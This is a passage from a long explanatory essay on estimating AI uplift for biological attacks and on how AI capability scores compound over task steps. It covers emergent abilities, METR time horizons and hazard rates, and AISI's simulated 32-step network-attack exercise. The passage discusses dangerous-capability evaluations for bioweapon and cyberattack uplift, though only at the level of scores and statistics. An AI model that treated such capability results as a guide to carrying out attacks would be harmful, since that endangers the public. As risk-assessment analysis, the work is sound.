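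The AI conversations are evidence that models could supply correct instructions, but not that a novice could carry them out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea about a postdoctoral researcher from Belgium who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one technique. He mastered it there but could not repeat it at home, perhaps because of a small difference in local conditions. She also cites research in which people needed several months to a year of working side by side to learn such skills.

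However, AI models can answer many questions that seem to require experience. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test with some questions meant to be answerable only by people who had tried a procedure. Every model in the comparison beat 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the expert consensus baseline of 80%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI often reached expert level on computer-based biology tasks, but neither this study nor OpenAI's test measured hands-on skill.

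Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a machine could ever tell whether cells look healthy, a judgement that researchers find hard to explain. SecureBio's virology test is some evidence against this view. As Ho and Berg note, its questions often include images and often rely on tacit knowledge, and o3 outscored most experts on it. But a person at a laboratory bench still has to notice what is worth asking about and act on the answer.

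Tacit knowledge includes several things, and AI affects them differently. A model can pass on practical advice that nobody had gathered in one place. It cannot steady a person's hands or identify a condition that nobody has measured, although it may suggest what to check before the next try. Brent and McKelvey therefore have a good case that tacit knowledge is a smaller barrier than the history suggests, but they have not shown that the barrier is gone. The 2025 trial is consistent with this, because more than half of the novices without AI passed the cell culture task, yet very few people in either group completed all the core tasks.

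Breivik also worked alone, which spared him the organisational problems of a covert programme. If AI let one person do the work of several specialists, it would weaken this organisational barrier as well as the knowledge barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not rule out that AI could help someone build a weapon. She objects to treating each new technology as either useless or decisive, and wants analysts to estimate how much each one would help a particular user.

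### Risk models that multiply guesses

One way to make such an estimate is to guess a probability for each stage of an attack and multiply. Peppin and colleagues describe a chain that runs from malicious intention through designing, making and testing an agent to releasing it. They argue that AI could improve access to information, usually an early stage, and still leave a successful attack unlikely. They knew of no study connecting AI's help with information to the later stages, and they call for research on the whole chain. Developers have to make some estimate in the meantime, and Ho and Berg quote Anthropic as saying that its best estimates of real-world uplift "rely on a probabilistic model".

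The first stage, intention, may be one of the least likely. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. If attacks are rare mainly because few capable people want to carry one out, we can infer little from their rarity about how hard the later stages are.

Small errors in the guesses multiply too. If the true probability is 60% at each of six stages and an analyst guesses 50%, the overall estimate is 1.6% instead of 4.7%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that this can mislead people because middling probabilities sound reasonable, so a long list of slightly low ones can make almost any event look very unlikely. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

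Multiplying step probabilities also tends to give answers that are too low because each probability after the first should assume that all the earlier steps succeeded, and people find that hard to imagine properly. Suppose an analyst thinks an attacker attempting a ten-step task is equally likely to be skilled, with a 95% chance of success at each step, or unskilled, with a 50% chance. An attacker who has passed nine steps is almost certainly skilled, so the probability for the tenth should be about 95%. An analyst who uses the average of 72.5% at every step will get 4% for the whole task instead of 30%. This is the same mistake as averaging over a mixed group of people. Similarly, if an attacker has passed several steps that the analyst thought very difficult, the analyst has probably overestimated the difficulty of the remaining steps too.

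Multiplication still gives the right result when the probabilities are right, and errors can also make an estimate too high. Leaving out a required stage with a 5% chance makes the result 20 times too high. An analyst can also list many alternative routes and overestimate each one. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each give a 26% chance that at least one works, but guessing 10% for each gives 65%. A critic who calls an estimate a multiple-stage fallacy therefore needs to say which probability is too low, or which retry, route or link between stages the analyst has missed.

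Describing the process stage by stage has changed experts' minds about how easy it would be for terrorists to make a biological weapon. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether they could do it, he first said it would be easy. She asked him to describe the process from beginning to end, and at each stage he thought of something else they would need to know or obtain. He concluded that it was not so simple, and former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

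These scientists' second answer is more credible than an outsider's list of guesses because they were naming obstacles they knew from their own work. Still, listing everything that could go wrong can make almost any project look harder, and there have been too few attacks to settle how far the scientists should have changed their minds. An analyst can at least estimate the chance of the whole attack both directly and stage by stage, and look for the reason if the two estimates are far apart.

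## Experiments on whether AI scores jump or rise smoothly

Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Much of the argument concerns the product rule, because many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Models are far easier to experiment on than people, since a researcher can run the same model thousands of times and make the task any length.

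### The first reports of sudden jumps

A language model's size usually means its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Larger models trained with more computation predict text better, and they improve regularly enough that researchers can forecast the gains. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of abilities that did not improve this smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

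Arithmetic was one of the main examples. On problems with two- and three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the version with 13 billion parameters was the first to do clearly better. Adding and subtracting four- or five-digit numbers required the version with 175 billion parameters. We would expect this from the product rule, because longer answers give a model more chances to make a mistake.

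Another of their examples shows that a null result may not hold for a larger model. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word's meaning depends on its sentence. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design might be the reason and proposed training one with a different design. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, later beat chance on the same test without that change.

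However, model size alone did not determine when an ability appeared. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance, while two larger models from other families did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Suppose each digit of a five-digit answer is one token, and larger models get each digit right more often. The table shows the same answers scored in two ways.

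| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1.0% |
| 60% | 2 | 7.8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then shoots up. Schaeffer and colleagues express this as a formula. If a model has N parameters, its chance of getting one token right is

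p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a constant and α is a negative number, so that p rises as the model grows. The chance of getting all L tokens right is then p^L, and the average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). The quantity (N/c)^α is the model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts text. It plays the same role as the per-step failure rate h, with tokens as the steps. Each halving of h requires the model to grow by the same factor. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say that this is false, but that the resulting curves still look like the published ones.

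Short tests and gaps between model sizes can also make a rise look more sudden than it is. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. The GPT-3 family had no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so nobody could see how scores changed between those sizes.

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation by asking four sizes of GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When answers had four or five digits, scores for fully correct answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by the number of changes needed to correct each one, performance improved smoothly with size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the product rule predicts.

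They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks with 39 main ways of scoring them. Two of these, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the claimed jumps. Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Finally, they produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. For example, models that got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters seemed to improve suddenly when they had to classify several in a row correctly to get any credit.

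Only exact match compounds success rates across steps. The multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% takes a model from no credit to full credit, even though the task has only one step. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of these tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. So the 92% figure supports their claim about scoring, but it doesn't show how many of the jumps came from multiplying steps.

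Wei and colleagues' own count suggests that compounding was not the main cause of the jumps. They sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by whether performance had jumped, and found that jumps were less common in arithmetic and mathematics tasks than in tasks about analogies or the different senses of a word. On many of the tasks labelled "multi-step", no model beat chance. The models may have been too unreliable at each step, which would fit the compounding argument, or they may have lacked a necessary skill.

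### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had already warned in their 2022 paper that exact-match scoring could hide small gains that compound. They showed on six tasks that the loss was improving even in models that still scored near chance. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, because on three tasks the jump remained when they used scores that give partial credit for resembling the right answer.

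That evidence is weaker than it looks, because some partial-credit scores are close to all-or-nothing. For example, Wei and colleagues used BLEU, which multiplies several measures of overlap. So, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, an answer that shares no run of four tokens with the correct answer scores zero.

Later replies used smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two multiple-choice exams to test models at different points in their training. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that the Brier score made the jumps disappear on other tasks, so smoother scores seem to remove some jumps but not all. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports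 simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, but these measures describe how a model writes rather than whether it succeeds at a task.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) provides the clearest counterexample. It describes an artificial retrieval task that, at a given difficulty, a model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers (the successive stages in which it processes text). The product rule alone never produces a strict threshold like this.

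Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for such cases, writing that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones were mirages. Schaeffer was blunter in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

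Each side may be right about different tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and others that models learn many separate small skills, with larger models learning more of them. A task that needs several of these skills would become possible only when a model had learned the last one. This resembles the compounding argument, except that each skill is either present or absent. If the hypothesis is right, researchers would have to test the skills separately to anticipate progress on the whole task.

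### When only the whole answer counts

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want from a model. Someone who needs a correct sum, for example, cannot use an answer with only four of its five digits right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a yes-or-no score but rises smoothly under a finer one. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the answer depends partly on what the score shows about mastery of the task.

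The score that matters for biological risk is also close to all-or-nothing. Calling a jump in that score a mirage is misleading, because the jump would be dangerous even if every step had improved smoothly.

The smoother score is still useful as a warning. In the table above, a model that improves from 20% to 60% on each digit has made half the possible progress but still gets fewer than 8% of whole answers right. Anyone who tracked accuracy on each digit would know that more correct whole answers were likely to follow.

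However, we can use this kind of warning to predict when the jump will come only if we know how the parts combine into the whole. We know this for arithmetic, because the answer is just a row of digits. Wei and colleagues could see the loss improving in small models but could not use it to predict the model size at which scores would rise. Predicting success at a biological task would be harder still, because the steps themselves are uncertain.

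### Scoring every step

Wei and colleagues proposed building an artificial task out of smaller ones and tracking how each part improves. Son, Ko and Choi (2025) did something similar in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*. They wrote programs that generate questions about Korean customs, each with a worked solution. One set of questions takes five steps, such as finding the date of a holiday, counting forward some days and converting the result to the lunar calendar. The other set takes up to seven steps and ends with a person's zodiac sign. They gave 20 models 50 questions from each set, and had GPT-4o compare every answer with the worked solution to find the first wrong step.

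Son and colleagues then fitted straight lines to the results of all but the five best models and used the lines to predict how those five would do. The predictions were accurate at every intermediate step but failed at the last one, where scores rose sharply. The researchers suggest that errors accumulated across the steps, which made a gradual improvement look like a new ability.

Their detailed results point at least as strongly to a single hard step. The table shows, for four of the models, the share of date questions each still had right after each step.

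| Model | First step | Second step | Third step | Fourth step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 74% | 50% | 30% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% | 54% | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 68% | 44% | 32% | 10% |
| o1-mini | 100% | 76% | 46% | 32% | 0% |

GPT-4o finished seven times as many questions as Qwen2.5-72B, although the two were nearly level after three steps. GPT-4o got the first four steps right on 20 questions and completed the last step on 14 of them, while Qwen2.5-72B completed it on 2 of 15. GPT-4o therefore reached the last step on about a third more questions, and its success rate on that step was about five times as high. GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini reached the last step equally often, but o1-mini never completed it.

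The zodiac questions show a similar pattern, even though their last step is a simple division. EXAONE3.5-32B reached that step on 11 questions and completed it on one, while GPT-4o reached it on 16 and completed it on all of them.

Son and colleagues expect that splitting the questions into smaller steps would show steady progress on all of them, but they did not test this. The straight lines were also a weak test on the date questions, because none of the weaker models got more than 10% of them right, and a line fitted to scores that low would fail to predict almost any later rise.

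GPT-4o may also have assigned some errors to the wrong step. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge each step of another model's work, found that judges are worse at locating the first error in long runs. If GPT-4o missed an early mistake and detected only that the final answer was wrong, it may have marked the last step as the error.

If the last step was the obstacle, scores on the earlier steps could not have shown how close a model was to finishing. A bottleneck late in a biological task would cause the same problem.

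### Lengthening the task

Sinha and colleagues kept the steps alike and varied how many there were, using a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They scored each addition separately, so one mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong.

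Five of the seven models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not fall to 50% until about turn 69.

The models became less accurate as a run went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues gave the models invented histories with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no mistakes, so length alone reduced accuracy. Adding mistakes lowered it further. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the share of mistakes rose.

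Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether the earlier answers in the history were all wrong or all right. In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could add no more than six. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. A constant success rate at each step is therefore a poor assumption for models that answer directly, but may be a better one for models that reason first.

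Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, examined how success rates fall as tasks get longer, using 10,664 runs across nine models and four kinds of artificial task. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared three curves: a geometric decline, in which each added step multiplies the success rate by the same factor; a threshold; and a straight line. The geometric curve, which the product rule predicts, fitted best in 28 combinations. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some length and then failing.

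One of the four tasks used agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. The agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16 links.

Some of these declines were much steeper than the product rule predicts. If the success rate per link is constant, doubling the number of links should square the overall success rate. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links, so it should have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16, but its actual rate was 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, where the rule predicts 45%. The individual figures are uncertain because each appears to come from only 15 runs. One small model did better with 16 links than with four.

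Mittal also reports that per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard rate. But a hazard rate covers only runs that have not yet failed, and these averages seem to include runs that had already gone wrong. A wrong intermediate result can make later steps wrong even if the model is no more likely to make a new mistake. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each addition separately.

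The two studies also seem to disagree about whether giving a model less of its history helps. In Mittal's experiments, doubling the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the model had its full history, and by about 50% when it had a shortened version. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history helped models that did not reason first. Both results could be right, because a history contains useful intermediate work as well as mistakes.

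Mittal's tasks were artificial and most of the models were small or old. Wang, Bai and colleagues used newer models and more realistic tasks in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). They collected over 3,100 runs in which versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 worked with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the researchers added subtasks, success rates held up at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for websites and later for operating systems and databases. Planning mistakes and forgotten instructions made up a growing share of the failures, which suggests that long tasks posed difficulties that short ones did not reveal.

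The drops may look sharper than they were, because Wang and colleagues counted subtasks rather than single actions. On websites, one added subtask could be a whole purchase that takes eight actions. If each action succeeds 90% of the time, one more purchase cuts the success rate by more than half under the product rule alone.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, concludes that it is useful to start by assuming errors at each step are independent, but that this assumption has not been confirmed. It finds that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers the failures.

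These experiments on length keep the model the same and make the task longer, whereas the compounding argument keeps the task the same and assumes that AI improves. Under the product rule, each result implies the other. But if success drops sharply beyond a certain task length, a better model might raise that length enough to cover a particular task. Success at that task could then go from rare to nearly certain between one model and the next, which is more sudden than the product rule allows. Testing this would require measuring success at the same task across many successive models.

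### People doing physical work with AI help

The experiments on AI systems working alone give good reasons to score individual steps as well as whole tasks. They also show that raising an average step's success rate to a power can give badly wrong forecasts of whole-task success. Results for people working in a laboratory with AI advice may depart from the product rule in other ways.

People usually get better with practice, as Sinha and colleagues note, while the models that answered directly got worse. Suppose a person starts a ten-step task with a 50% chance of success and gains five percentage points at each step. The chance of finishing is then 3.3%, compared with 0.1% if the person never improves. But this much learning is plausible only if the steps are alike. Adding one number is good practice for adding the next, whereas a laboratory procedure may require a new skill at each stage.

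Recovering from mistakes is also different in lab work, where a person who spoils a sample often has no saved copy to return to. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved copies of an AI agent's work so that it could return to an earlier point and try again with what it had learned. This raised both the rate of whole-task success and the average progress on a checklist of requirements.

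The AI's mistakes could also affect a person's work. If someone seeks help in one long conversation, bad advice near the start might make later advice worse. Starting a new conversation or using a model that reasons before answering might avoid this, but Sinha and colleagues tested addition, not advice to a person.

A direct test would randomly assign people to harmless laboratory procedures of different lengths, with and without AI, and score every step. Researchers could then check whether the gains at each step predict the gain on the longer procedures. They could also check whether one step limited overall success, as the lunar calendar conversion seems to have done for Qwen2.5-72B.

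## Records of AI agents on long tasks

Most experiments that lengthened a task used artificial work, such as adding up numbers. METR has a longer record of AI agents on realistic software work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested models released since 2019 on 170 tasks. The easiest, such as picking the right file from a list, took a person a few seconds, while others took a skilled programmer eight hours or more. Success rates fell as tasks got longer. The shape of that decline affects how rarely we should expect agents to succeed at a very long task, and how quickly success could become common.

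### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues first paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. They took the average time of the people who succeeded as the length of each task, and used their own estimates for 21 tasks that nobody had timed. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every run as a pass or a fail. For each agent they fitted a curve:

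P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply P falls as t increases. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. This horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (early 2025), doubling about every seven months.

An agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. This gap matters for any work made of many parts. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. To have an even chance of completing ten separate tasks in a row, it must complete each one 93% of the time. On METR's curve, that limits each task to less than three minutes, so the ten tasks add up to less than half an hour of human work, compared with one hour for a single task at the same odds.

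Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to confidently measure time horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%, which long chains of steps require.

Human time is also a loose measure of how hard a task is, so a minute of human work can't be treated as a standard step with a fixed chance of failure. When METR had outside contractors fix problems in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

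### Faster growth and a ceiling on measurement

Horizons have grown faster since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Adding Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, shortens this to four months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If the per-step failure rate halved every four months, success at a fixed task would rise from 1% to 50% in about 11 months, instead of 19 at the older pace.

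The newest time horizon estimates are the least certain, because the best models now pass most of METR's tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that the results have become more sensitive to analytical choices. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of older models.

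METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage of the update, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker on tasks requiring judgment.

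### Does failure become less likely as a task goes on?

In 2025 Ord explained why agents succeed less often on longer tasks by a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failure in every minute the work would take a human. An agent's 50% horizon then works like a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of getting through any hour of that work and a 25% chance of getting through two.

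Ord's model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data he used, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of a quarter close enough to the predicted third, given the noise.

Unlike the AI agents, the people in METR's data did not fit a constant hazard rate. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would predict 6% success at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same result.

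Ord changed his mind about AI agents in February 2026. Hamilton (2026) had fitted a slightly more flexible curve to METR's data, called a Weibull curve:

P = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the overall scale and k sets how the hazard rate changes. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If k is below 1, failure becomes less likely as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it becomes more likely. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. He was persuaded that the models' hazard rates decline because every model's k differed from 1 in the same direction, by more than chance would explain. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

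The table shows what three values of k would mean for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The first value is Ord's typical figure for AI, and the last is only an illustration.

| Length of task | Falling hazard rate (k = 0.6) | Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | Rising hazard rate (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 84% | 93% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 25% | 14% |
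| 4 hours | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 10 hours | 6% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

With a falling hazard rate, the agent occasionally completes tasks far beyond its horizon but is less reliable on short ones. Its 99% horizon would be about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard rate. With a rising hazard rate, the agent is reliable on short tasks but almost never completes very long ones.

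The value of k also affects how quickly the success rate rises as AI improves. According to Ord, k has changed little between older and newer models, and progress has come from a lower hazard rate throughout the task. If that continues, going from 1% to 50% success at a fixed task would take 2.7 doublings of the horizon if the hazard rate is constant (k = 1), 4.6 if it falls during the task (k = 0.6), and 1.8 if it rises (k = 1.5). At four months per doubling, that is about 11, 18 and 7 months. A hazard rate that falls during the task would therefore make the increase in success more gradual than the simple product rule suggests.

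However, METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and the two differ greatly at high success rates. In one of Ord's examples, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right.

### Differences between tasks can look like a falling hazard rate

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that even a perfect measurement of such a curve could not settle whether the hazard rate falls within a task. Each task in METR's collection has only one length, so the ten-hour tasks are different from the one-hour tasks. Suppose every task has a constant hazard rate, but the rate is low for some tasks and high for others. At short lengths, an agent passes many tasks of both kinds. At long lengths, nearly all its successes come from the low-hazard tasks, so the success rate falls more slowly than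 the average hazard rate would suggest. Mixing people of different skill produces the same effect, which Ord mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that a curve with k below 1 is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

The two explanations have different implications for a particular task, such as making a virus. If the hazard rate falls within tasks, an agent with a 6% success rate on ten-hour tasks may have a small chance of completing each one, and repeated attempts would help. If tasks differ, the agent may almost always complete a few of them and almost never complete the rest. The 6% would then be a poor guide to any single task, and repeated attempts would usually not help.

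Results from repeated runs suggest large differences between tasks. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task were all passes or all failures. About 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. Another analysis that Zhao cites estimated the task length at which an agent has an even chance of passing four times out of four. This length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would have been four times shorter if all tasks had the same constant hazard rate.

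Zhao uses repeated runs to estimate whether the hazard rate rises or falls during a task. If the rate is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a similar two-hour task once. If the rate falls, passing the one-hour task twice is harder, because the agent goes through the early period, when failure is most likely, both times. If the rate rises, passing it twice is easier, because the agent never reaches the second hour, when failure is more likely. Researchers can therefore compare the share of tasks an agent passes twice with the share of longer tasks it passes once.

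When Zhao did this with METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. In the newer of METR's two data releases, passing a task twice was about as hard for the typical leading model as passing a single task 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising rate. In the older release, the evidence for a rising rate was statistically clear for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times.

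The evidence for a rising rate is fragile, though. In the newer release, only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in that way gave a clear result. When Zhao used only the tasks that people had timed, none of the ten leading models in that release gave one. The method also assumes that an agent's runs on the same task are independent and that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If runs launched together tend to succeed or fail together for technical reasons, the estimate will be biased towards a rising rate. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding for the paper, though Zhao reports checking the proofs and results.

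Even a correct estimate could mean either that errors build up during a task or that longer tasks are harder for AI than their extra length suggests. To tell which, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums. Earlier mistakes did not affect the models in their study that reasoned before answering, which is a reason not to assume that errors always build up.

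METR's record does not yet show that success on very long tasks falls more slowly than the product rule predicts. Averaged over many very long tasks, agents may still succeed occasionally, even if their chance of success on a particular one is close to zero.

### Steps passed and attacks completed

A time horizon summarises results from many tasks, each marked pass or fail. To see how progress on individual steps relates to finishing the whole task, researchers need a single long task with a score for every step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses one such task as an example, a 32-step AISI exercise that simulates an attack on a company's network. AISI estimates the exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours.

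AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 of the 32 steps over ten runs and never finished. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten runs. In later tests by AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart of steps completed, on which earlier models such as GPT-4o level off early however much computation they use.

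Between Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed rose by about two-fifths, while the share of attempts that completed the whole attack rose from zero to three in ten. Counting only completed attacks would have shown no difference between Opus 4.6 and much weaker models, even though Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average.

The average would still have been a poor guide to the completion rate. The table compares the actual completion rates with those the product rule would predict if all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure.

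| Model | Average steps passed | Implied success rate per step | Predicted completions | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 of 32 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Both models finished less often than predicted. With only ten runs each, this could be chance, since a model with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. It could also mean that many runs stopped at a few steps that were much harder than the others. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines three complete attacks of 32 steps each with seven incomplete runs that averaged about 18, just past the middle.

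Ten runs are also too few for fine comparisons between models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as three completions against six would still appear more than a third of the time. But if Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as none against six would appear only about 1% of the time.

AISI also tests models on separate cybersecurity tasks, most of which need fewer skills than the full exercise. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. It also solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. But it finished the full 20-hour exercise only three times in ten. If the hazard rate were the same in both kinds of test, a model that almost never failed eight-hour tasks should rarely fail a 20-hour one. The exercise must therefore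 contain some difficulty that the separate tasks lack, such as a hard step or the need to keep track of a long plan.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The two models had performed about equally well on the separate tasks. AISI notes that a record of steps passed does not show whether a model stalled because it lacked a skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long attack.

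The rate of completion also depends on when and how researchers test. The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's second exercise, but the newer version finished it three times in ten. A developer that tested only at each new release could miss a change like this. More computation also helped, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond the computation limit AISI set for each run.

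### When final success misstates a skill

In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such failures. One of their computer security tasks was meant to test whether an agent could remember something and use it later. The agent had to find a piece of information, carry out between two and 20 other actions, and then use the information.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash finished only five of 15 runs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro finished all 15. In nine of its ten failed runs, Flash never found the information it was supposed to remember, so those failures don't show a poor memory. It finished five of the six runs in which it did find the information.

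Shao and colleagues suspected that Flash was searching in the wrong way, so they tested this with 87 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run included a hint that removed the suspected obstacle, and the other included a message of the same length with nothing useful in it. The hint raised the share of runs that found the information from 66% to 95%, and the share that finished the task from 64% to 94%. The two gains were almost equal because Flash completed the rest of the task about 98% of the time once it had the information. The product rule predicts this result when one step is weak and the others are reliable.

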